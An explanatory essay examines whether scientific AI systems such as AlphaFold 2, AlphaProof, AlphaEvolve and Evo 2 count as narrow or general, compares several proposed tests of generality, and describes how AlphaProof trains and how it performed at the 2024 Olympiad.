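# Scientific AI systems between narrow and general, and what they show about the benefits of general AI

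## What is disputed, and which systems are at issue?

AI systems now do part of the work in several sciences, including predicting protein shapes, searching for mathematical proofs, rewriting algorithms to run faster, and estimating what a mutation will do to a gene. Some of these systems do a single job, while others contain or resemble the general-purpose language models behind chatbots, which accept almost any task a user can put into words. People who disagree about where AI development should go cite the same scientific successes for opposite conclusions, and part of their disagreement is about whether the systems behind those successes are narrow or general.

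A narrow AI system performs well on one task or a few related tasks. A general system performs well, or can learn to, on many different kinds of tasks. Generality comes in degrees, and researchers have proposed competing tests for it.

### The two arguments

According to the sufficiency argument, the world can have the great scientific benefits of AI without general AI. The extrapolation argument starts from much the same successes, but its conclusion is that general AI will bring larger ones. The italicized premise in each argument depends on classifying the systems as narrow or general.

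The sufficiency argument:

1. Certain AI systems have brought great scientific benefits, or can bring them.
2. *Those systems are narrow.*
3. Systems of the same kind can deliver the great benefits still to come.
4. Therefore, the great scientific benefits of AI do not require general AI.

The extrapolation argument:

1. Certain AI systems have produced valuable scientific results.
2. *Those systems are general, or a general part of them produced the results.*
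3. As AI systems become more general and more capable, results of this sort will become larger.
4. Therefore, general AI will bring larger scientific benefits than present systems have brought.

Each argument depends on its italicised premise, and the same system cannot simply count as evidence for both. Even if its premise holds, either argument can fail for reasons unrelated to classification. Someone might accept that every past success came from a narrow system but doubt that more narrow systems will solve the remaining problems. Similarly, a general model's decisive contribution to one branch of mathematics might not convince someone that the same will happen in medicine.

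Writers often leave part of the extrapolation argument unstated. For example, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) begins with the potential of artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at nearly all mental work) to open up new areas of science, and then introduces two systems for proving theorems. A reader who takes these systems as evidence for the opening claim is assuming that they are a step towards general AI.

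### AlphaFold 2 and Gemini as the clear cases

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) published in 2021, is one of the clearest examples of a narrow system in science. It predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein, a chain of amino acids, folds. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) lists the system's inputs: the protein's amino-acid sequence, the aligned sequences of evolutionarily related proteins, and the known structures of a few similar proteins, if any exist. The related sequences help because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so paired changes suggest which parts of the chain lie close to each other. The system outputs a position in space for every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimates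 how reliable the prediction is for each amino acid.

The developers trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. They then used a first version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained the same design again from scratch on a mixture of these and the archive's structures. The design has knowledge about proteins built in, and much of it makes sense only for a chain of atoms. Its main part keeps a table of relations between pairs of amino acids and updates them in groups of three, because the distances among any three points must be consistent. A later part treats each amino acid as a small rigid body and rotates and shifts it into place.

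Biologists use the predictions for many purposes, such as interpreting images from electron microscopes, because protein structures are widely useful. But AlphaFold 2 does only one task, predicting those structures. Jumper and colleagues found it much weaker on a closely related task, predicting proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other, different protein chains, and they left full complexes of such chains to a future system.

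Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose language models, is at the other end. The same model can summarise a contract, translate a letter, write a computer program or suggest an experiment, because a user gives it a new task by writing new instructions rather than designing a new network. Gemini does not do all of these equally well, and like other language models it sometimes states falsehoods with confidence, but generality concerns the range of tasks and does not require perfection at any of them. Some of the disputed systems use Gemini as a component, which is one reason they are hard to classify.

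### Four disputed cases

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It combines a network first trained on code and mathematical text with the trial-and-error method of AlphaZero, an earlier program that mastered chess and Go (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

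AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, has Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the better ones. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to open problems in mathematics and to Google's chips, data centres and training software.

Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the model was trained on 9 trillion base pairs (the paired "letters" of DNA) from all domains of life, and it can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences.

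Virtual cell models are designed to predict how a cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or the loss of a gene. Many learn from measurements of gene activity in single cells, and their builders hope they will generalise to cells and changes that no laboratory has yet tested.

### Terms for how the systems work

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives a high probability to "Paris". It can write whole pages by predicting one token after another.

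Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a network learns general patterns from a very large body of data. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* explains that Evo 2 went through the same kind of pretraining as a language model, learning to predict the next token, except that its tokens were the letters of DNA. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of further training for a particular purpose. For example, Hubert and colleagues pretrained the AlphaProof network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 examples from human-written Lean proofs. Each example paired an unfinished proof with the step that the proof's author took next.

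A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can then adapt it to many tasks. The Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) to stress that such a model is central to what people build on it but incomplete by itself. Developers can adapt Gemini, for example, to answer customers or to translate mathematics into Lean. Models derived from a foundation model inherit its defects. A domain foundation model, such as Evo 2, is trained on data from a single field. A base model is any pretrained model that a larger system is built on.

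Zero-shot use means applying a model to a task without training it further for that task. For example, a biologist can compare the probability Evo 2 assigns to a stretch of DNA with and without a mutation, and treat a sharp drop in probability as a sign that the mutation is harmful, although nobody fine-tuned the model on harmful mutations.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts itself to make better-rewarded choices more likely. AlphaProof loses one point for every step it takes in a proof, so training pushes it towards short proofs. It also uses search, exploring many possible continuations before settling on one. At each point in an unfinished proof, the network suggests promising next steps and estimates how much difficulty remains, and the search mostly explores the branches that look best.

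A verifier is a program that checks or scores a proposed answer automatically. AlphaProof uses Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid. For AlphaEvolve, the user has to write the verifier. If the user wants the largest possible network of points and lines with a certain property, the verifier runs the proposed program, checks that the network it builds has the property, and returns the network's size as the score. Novikov and colleagues describe the need for an automatic verifier as a limitation, because it rules out tasks that need experiments by hand. Programs can grade many tasks in mathematics and computing, but in biology the final check is often a laboratory experiment, so a method that relies on thousands of quick attempts does not transfer easily.

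The scaffold is the program around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. AlphaEvolve's scaffold stores earlier programs in a database and sends a few of them to Gemini in a prompt with their scores. It applies the edits Gemini returns, passes the new program to the verifier, and repeats the process. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) summarizes the loop as two main components, a language model that varies the programs and an evaluator that scores them.

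An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Jumper and colleagues removed two of the databases that AlphaFold 2 searches for related sequences, first separately and then together. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale without the first, 0.7 without the second, and 6.1 without both. Each database could largely substitute for the other, so removing them only one at a time would have suggested that neither contributed much. The same mistake is possible when measuring how much a general language model contributes to a larger system.

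A baseline is a simple method that researchers compare with a more complex one. For a model that predicts how a cell responds to the loss of a gene, one baseline is to predict that nothing changes. This prediction is often nearly right, because many genes in a cell barely react to any given intervention. A model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what it has learned unless readers can compare it with the baseline's accuracy.

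### Two different reasons why the cases are hard

AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve are hard to classify because each is a hybrid system, which joins a general language model to specialised parts such as search or a proof checker. AlphaEvolve calls on Gemini every time it needs a new idea. In AlphaProof, a fine-tuned Gemini model translated about a million mathematical problems into Lean beforehand for the system to practise on, and a separate network looks for the proofs. Someone who classifies systems by the tasks they perform may well call both narrow, even though each has a general model among its components.

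Google has described AlphaEvolve as both general-purpose and specialised, and the two descriptions are compatible because they compare it with different systems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a tool for "general-purpose algorithm discovery", which is broad compared with earlier systems that handled one type of algorithm. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, written for customers, describes a specialised agent and warns them against treating it as a general-purpose assistant for programmers, the kind that takes any request in plain language.

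Evo 2 poses a different problem because it works without a general language model and reads only DNA. DNA bears on many questions, though, so people describe Evo 2 in both general and narrow terms. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* classes it as a general-purpose genomic model. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, credits it with a "generalist understanding of the tree of life" in Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). Whether breadth within one field amounts to generality depends on how one counts tasks. Judging a mutation in a human cancer gene and composing a bacterial genome are very different jobs to a geneticist, but they look like similar tasks on the same kind of string to someone who has seen Gemini both draft a contract and debug a program.

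The ambiguity of the term "virtual cell" adds to the dispute. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* lists five meanings, from a spatial simulation to a digital twin of a single patient, and adopts a modest one: a model that estimates a measurable response to a specified genetic or chemical intervention in a defined cellular context, and that researchers can score on data not used to train it. In *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence*, Bunne, Roohani and colleagues (2024) propose something far larger, a set of linked foundation models that would represent molecules, cells and tissues across species. Any scientist could then use these models to build "virtual instruments" that run simulated experiments. A model that fits the modest definition might be quite narrow. The larger system would be very broad by the standards of biology, but it is still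 a plan and does not extend beyond the life sciences.

Hybrids and domain foundation models therefore call for different evidence. For a hybrid, the useful experiment is to replace or remove the general model and check whether the system still gets the same results. If it doesn't, the system does little to support the sufficiency argument, even if it performs only a few tasks, because someone had to build a general model first. A domain foundation model may have no such part to remove, so the useful test is how far its abilities extend to tasks, species and cell types unlike those in its training data.

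## By what tests is an AI system called narrow or general?

AlphaFold 2 is narrow and Gemini is much more general by almost any definition, but the reasons differ between definitions. A definition may be based on how many tasks a system does well, how quickly it learns, what its users can ask for, or how much work people must do before it can take on something new. A system can be general by one of these tests and narrow by another, so writers who disagree about whether a system is narrow may be applying different tests.

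### Breadth of tasks at a set level of performance

The best-known test measures how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", proposed a table with levels of performance down the side and generality across the top. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. An "emerging" system is roughly equal to an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

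The table has only two columns for generality. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Under this test, even a huge scientific success does not make a system less narrow. AlphaFold is "Superhuman Narrow AI" in the version of the table that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies it the same way because it predicts a protein's structure from its sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. Morris and colleagues put early chatbots in the general column, but at the lower "emerging" level.

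Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and nobody can forecast an AI agent's impact without knowing how narrow or general it is. They propose five degrees, above a zero for systems that can do nothing:

- **G.1:** one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones
- **G.2:** a set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games
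- **G.3:** several domains that call on different cognitive abilities, such as language and logic
- **G.4:** most domains of human cognitive work
- **G.5:** all of them

They rate AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and the chatbots ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. They rate autonomy separately, and the car scores higher on it than either chatbot.

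The breadth test's weakness is that somebody has to choose the tasks and the pass mark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's upper degrees also refer to human cognitive work, which leaves no obvious place for a system with many abilities that people lack, such as reading raw DNA. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the "Levels" paper, still finds that the field lacks empirical grounding, and proposes a list of human cognitive abilities that a general system should match.

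### Efficiency in learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that counting skills rewards the wrong thing. With enough training data and built-in knowledge, developers can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that copes badly with anything new. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking into account how much the system knew at the start (its "priors"), how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differed from what it had seen. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) reduces the idea to a ratio:

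$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{speed of acquiring new skills}}{\text{experience, knowledge and structural priors needed}}$$

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million, with advice on good play that its programmers wrote into the code. The breadth test counts the game equally for both, but Chollet's measure rates the first program much higher, because it could presumably learn many other games with as little practice and help. AlphaFold 2 does poorly on this measure because its skill came from a design full of knowledge about proteins and from a large archive of solved structures, and little of either would help it learn something else.

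Researchers usually apply the idea through Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Some evidence supports this. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared language models' ARC scores with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found that models with higher ARC scores did not reliably rank higher. Human preference isn't a clean measure of generality either, so the mismatch doesn't show which of the two is at fault.

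The denominator of the ratio is also hard to measure. Researchers can quantify experience and priors in several ways, and it is unclear how to total the experience of a model pretrained on a very large body of text. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue favorable to Chollet's definition, still expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency.

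### Performance across all computable environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove the choice of tasks altogether by including every task that a computer could pose. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe an agent that takes actions and receives observations and rewards from an environment. A game of chess is an environment in this sense, and so is a series of bets on coin tosses. They define the agent's universal intelligence as

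$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the score of the agent $\pi$. Formally, an agent is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
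- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they chose these weights to reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, but its next term is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because it follows from a simpler rule.

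Their example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. It would get a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment is complex and has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. AlphaFold 2 would presumably score close to zero for the same reasons as Deep Blue.

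Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute $K$ for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Switching languages changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but a change of ten bits alters a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but disputes the appeal to Occam's razor, rejecting simplicity as the basis for weighting them. The measure is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, defines progress in AI as a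 rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg–Hutter score.

### Intended purpose and the tasks users can request

Regulators need a test that is easier to apply. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) explain in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* that discussion of the European Union's AI Act often links generality to purpose, so that a system with more varied uses is more general-purpose. They find this ambiguous, because people can describe a single use at several levels of detail. They lean towards calling a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks. One way to estimate the number of tasks is to list the functions that the system offers to other programs through its interface.

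This standard does not depend on what happens inside the system. A large company has accountants, sales staff and recruiters, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues would call it specialised if it offers its customers only a few well-specified services. The same applies to software, however many parameters it has. By this standard, a hybrid system can be narrow whatever models it contains.

The paper acknowledges that its definition is not fully rigorous. Some functions are much broader than others. A language model might have only one function, continuing whatever text it receives, so counting functions would make it highly specialised even though people can use it to produce translations, recipes and computer programs. The count also depends as much on the product as on the model. If a company offered Gemini only through a button marked "translate", customers would have a narrow system, but the model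 would keep all its abilities.

### Human adjustment for each new task

Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, builds a whole test on that kind of dependence. It counts the settings that a person has to choose for each new task, such as the type of network, the number of layers or the size of each training step. Kriuk's adaptivity index for a system $S$ on a range of tasks $T$ is

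$$\alpha(S,T) = \left(1 - \frac{h(S,T)}{h_{\max}(T)}\right)\rho(S,T)$$

Here $h$ is the number of settings that people must choose for a typical task, $h_{\max}$ is the number for a specialised system tuned entirely by hand, and $\rho$ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialised system's. If the specialised system needs 50 settings, and a new system needs 5 and performs 95 per cent as well, the new system's index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A system that needs no settings but performs only 60 per cent as well scores 0.6.

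Kriuk distinguishes adaptivity from generality. A program that tunes itself to one family of equations could score 1 on that family and be useless elsewhere, so the index means little unless one knows how wide $T$ is. Large language models cover many tasks but can score lower, because Kriuk also counts choosing a prompt or a fine-tuning method as human adjustment.

Kriuk concedes that the index is crude, and developers could game it by moving their choices into constants fixed during training. It comes from an independent monograph with no experiments, so its practical value is unproven. But it draws attention to the work that engineers do between one success and the next, which the other tests can miss.

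### How many tasks does a translation model do?

One could say that a model that translates between any two of 100 languages does one task, translation. One could also count each direction between two languages as a separate task, which gives 100 × 99 = 9,900 tasks. A professional translator might add that contracts, poems and medical notes need different skills, which would multiply the number again. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the same use can also be described as different kinds of activity. If a social media platform uses a language model to translate messages, its use could be "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next token". The same model looks very general under some of these descriptions and highly specialised under others.

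The problem affects most of the tests. The breadth test and the count of user requests require a number of tasks, Chollet's measure requires a range of tasks, and Kriuk's index requires both a range and a way to tell where one task ends and the next begins. Only Legg and Hutter's measure avoids it, because it includes every computable environment and weights them by complexity, but nobody can compute the resulting score.

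Dhar and colleagues offer a way to manage without counting. They define the generality of a model $M$ as its expected performance on a task $t$ drawn at random from a distribution $Q$:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the model's performance on the task, from 0 to 1. This helps with the translator. If translation makes up a tenth of the distribution, dividing it into 9,900 smaller tasks changes nothing as long as their shares still add up to a tenth. But someone has to decide that translation deserves a tenth, so the dispute moves from how to count tasks to how to weight them.

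They also propose measuring how widely a model's successes are spread across tasks arranged by difficulty. A narrow spread counts as general because it means the model handles the easy tasks and then fails consistently beyond some point. Dhar and colleagues claim that this measure doesn't change when people relabel the tasks. As they write the formula, however, a model that succeeds at only one in a hundred tasks at each level up to a certain difficulty comes out ten times as general as one that succeeds at every task up to the same point. Dividing by each model's overall success rate would remove that result, but the two models would then tie, and a test of generality should tell them apart.

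So any count of a system's tasks seems to depend on a list or weighting that someone has chosen for a purpose. Such counts can still support a fair comparison if the chooser states the list and applies the same level of detail to every system. For example, someone who counts each pair of languages as a task for the translator should count each family of proteins as a task for AlphaFold 2.

### Are humans general?

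The breadth test and Chollet's measure both use people as the point of comparison. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denied that human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun then answered at length in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which also reports the exchange.

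Universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter defined it, is the ability to do well across all computable environments. Hassabis apparently used "general intelligence" to mean something else, the capacity to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He and Musk argued that the brain has this capacity because it is general in the sense of a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind. They doubt that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine, and say that even if it were, a real person with limited memory, time and attention could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because people cannot perceive the problems beyond them.

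In its everyday sense, and in most of the tests above, "general" means able to do or learn a wide range of unlike tasks, and people plainly can. It does not have to mean scoring high on Legg and Hutter's scale or meeting Hassabis's standard. Legg and Hutter themselves suspected that humans might not score very high on their scale, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet because it allows unlimited resources. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory is also equivalent to a Turing machine, but that alone does not make it generally intelligent.

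Some of the paper's evidence also concerns skill more than range. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with a computer, but this comparison doesn't measure how many other things he can learn. Their stronger objection is that it is circular to define generality by what humans do and then name humans as the model of generality.

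In place of general intelligence, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the capacity to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks, and they say it most resembles Chollet's definition. A system that met this standard would be more general than any person on nearly every test described here, so much of the disagreement is about the word "general". They also leave "useful" undefined, so they still face the problem of deciding which tasks count and how much.

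### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue mathematically that a system able to do anything computable is not feasible. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, for the claim that no single algorithm works best on every problem.

To see how the theorem works, imagine three closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize. There are eight ways to fill them. If a searcher opens box A and finds a prize, four arrangements remain, and boxes B and C each contain a prize in two of them. The same is true if box A is empty. Opening a box therefore gives no information about the unopened ones, so no strategy for choosing the next box beats any other when averaged over all eight arrangements. Wolpert and Macready proved that this holds for search problems of any finite size. Averaged equally over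 every possible problem, all methods that never check the same option twice perform the same.

The theorem applies only to performance averaged equally over every possible problem. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn, and for each one in which a clue helps, there is another in which the same clue misleads. Averaged over all possible continuations of 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, the answer 10 is no better than 58. But the problems scientists face are not drawn evenly from that collection. The paired changes that AlphaFold 2 uses in related protein sequences are a real regularity, and on real proteins a method that uses them beats one that ignores them. The theorem is no argument against such a method, or against a system that uses many such regularities across many fields.

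How a test averages performance across environments greatly affects its result. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight, and under that weighting their crude record-keeping program does better overall than a program that acts at random. A system can score higher or lower on this formula without excelling in every computable environment, which Goldfeder and colleagues rightly say no finite system could do.

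They also argue from resources, without relying on the theorem. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks, each task gets less. This would be decisive if tasks had nothing in common, but they acknowledge that what a system learns on one task can help with another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favour specialised systems themselves, cite a statistical result called Stein's paradox. Someone estimating three or more separate quantities can get a lower total expected error by pooling the data than by estimating each quantity only from its own data. They add that the result ignores the amount of computation required. Training on unlike tasks can also worsen performance when the tasks compete for the same network's capacity. Experiments on each task are therefore needed to find out whether a generalist does worse than a specialist.

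Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised AI systems to outperform general ones in science, and AlphaFold is their main example. They doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could match a dedicated protein-folding system unless it developed specialised parts. Some large models already send each query to a specialised part of the network, so a system can be specialised internally and still accept a very wide range of requests.

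### A checklist for the disputed systems

The last two columns give rough answers for the clear cases.

| Test | What to ask about a system | AlphaFold 2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | How many unlike tasks does it do at a stated level, and who chose the list? | One | Many, at uneven levels |
| Learning efficiency | How much data and built-in knowledge does it need for a new skill? | New training data and probably a new design | Often only instructions, but after vast pretraining |
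| All computable environments | Would it do well in many simple settings unlike its own? | Almost certainly not | Probably in many, though nobody can compute the score |
| Purpose and user requests | What is it for, and what can outside users ask it to do? | Predict a protein structure | Almost anything they can put into words |
| Human adjustment | What must people choose or rebuild for each new task? | The network and its training | A prompt, and sometimes fine-tuning |

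## Is AlphaProof a narrow system?

AlphaProof has the single task of looking for a proof of a given mathematical statement, much as another system might only predict the shapes of proteins. However, the statement can come from many branches of mathematics, and Google DeepMind used Gemini to write nearly all the problems AlphaProof trained on. In 2026 the company presented AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini writes the proofs and can call AlphaProof for help with individual steps. Both systems use Lean to check their work, but the question of whether they are narrow needs a separate answer for each.

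### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean is a piece of code with an exact meaning. Its proof is also code, which a small trusted program called the kernel checks. People usually build the proof in steps, using commands called tactics. These change the proof state, which Lean displays as a list of what they may assume and what they still have to prove (the goals).

Suppose someone wants to prove that for every whole number $n$ there is a prime number larger than $n$. In an example from Hubert and colleagues, a tactic defines $p$ as the smallest prime factor of $n! + 1$, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. If $n$ is 4, then $n! + 1$ is 25 and $p$ is 5. The remaining goal is to show that $p$ is larger than $n$. If it were not, $p$ would divide both $n!$ and $n! + 1$, so it would also divide 1, which no prime does. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the whole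 proof.

One tactic, called "sorry", closes any goal without proving it. It lets people compile a half-finished proof, but a proof counts only if it contains no "sorry". Users also rely on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. If Mathlib lacks a concept, someone has to define it before anyone can state a problem about it in Lean.

Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as written in code. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* that a correct proof doesn't show that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Several of the results below may include such mismatches, known as misformalisations.

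### How AlphaProof trains

AlphaZero could practise chess by playing itself from the opening position. Mathematics has no equivalent starting point, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to prove, and people had written far too few of these in Lean.

Hubert and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write the formal statements. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand and explained their reasoning for about 50 of them. The team fine-tuned Gemini on this material, had it produce more translations, and added to the training material those that a low-powered version of AlphaProof could prove equivalent to an expert's. The resulting translator turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, because it wrote several versions of each problem and the team reran it as it improved. People had formalised only about 3,500 of the problems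 in AlphaProof's main training by hand.

Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60 per cent of the time, but only a third of the time in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Wrong translations were still useful for practice, because any well-formed statement gives AlphaProof something to prove or disprove.

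In the main training loop, a scheduler picks a statement and tells AlphaProof either to prove it or to disprove it. The search then chooses among the suggestions of the network, which has 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Apart from one adjustment to the network's probabilities, it picks the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

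- $s$ is the current proof state.
- $Q(s,a)$ is higher the fewer steps AlphaProof expects to need after the tactic.
- $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives the tactic.
- $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has already followed the tactic from this state, and the sum adds up those numbers for all the available tactics.
- $c(s)$ sets the weight of exploration.

Suppose $c(s)$ is 1. The search has tried one tactic 15 times, and the network gives it a probability of 0.6. The search has never tried a second tactic, which has a probability of 0.1. The second part of the formula is about 0.15 for the first tactic and 0.39 for the second, so the search tries the second tactic next unless the first has a $Q$ at least 0.24 higher.

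When a tactic splits a goal into several smaller goals that all need proofs, AlphaProof counts only the steps in the longest branch. If one goal takes three steps and another takes eight, it counts eight, not eleven. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

The network trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean confirms. The scheduler prioritises statements that AlphaProof solves on some attempts but not others, and allows more search time after failures. This loop took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU days.

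AlphaProof can keep training after it is given a very hard problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and lemmas (smaller results that may help with the main one), and an ordinary program adds small systematic changes. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for a single problem, and a copy of AlphaProof then trains on them and on the original.

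Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems, none of them pure geometry. With two minutes of search on one chip per problem, it solved 33.2 per cent. Twelve hours of search raised this to 43.7 per cent, and training on variants for an average of 500 TPU days per problem raised it to 58.3 per cent. The last gain comes from Gemini's variants, the program's variants and much more computing, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. Even after this training, AlphaProof solved only a fifth of the combinatorics problems, compared with about three quarters of those in number theory and algebra.

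### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of them, two in algebra and one in number theory. These included problem 6, the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system specialised in Olympiad geometry, solved the geometry problem. At the time, Mathlib's geometry was too incomplete for AlphaProof's developers to state many such problems in Lean. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

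Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, which was within the silver-medal range and one point short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the proofs by the official rules and gave each full marks. But the conditions differed from those of the contest in several ways:

- Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. In a side experiment, the Gemini translator also managed the three that AlphaProof went on to solve.
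- All three of those problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions that...". Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers for each such problem, and these included the correct one. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99 per cent of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98 per cent for problem 2, but only 7 per cent for problem 6.
- Each of AlphaProof's proofs took two to three days of training on variants, far longer than contestants have.

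Each of AlphaProof's solutions began with a Gemini guess that AlphaProof then proved correct. General language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 Olympiad with proofs written in natural language.

### AlphaProof as a tool for Gemini

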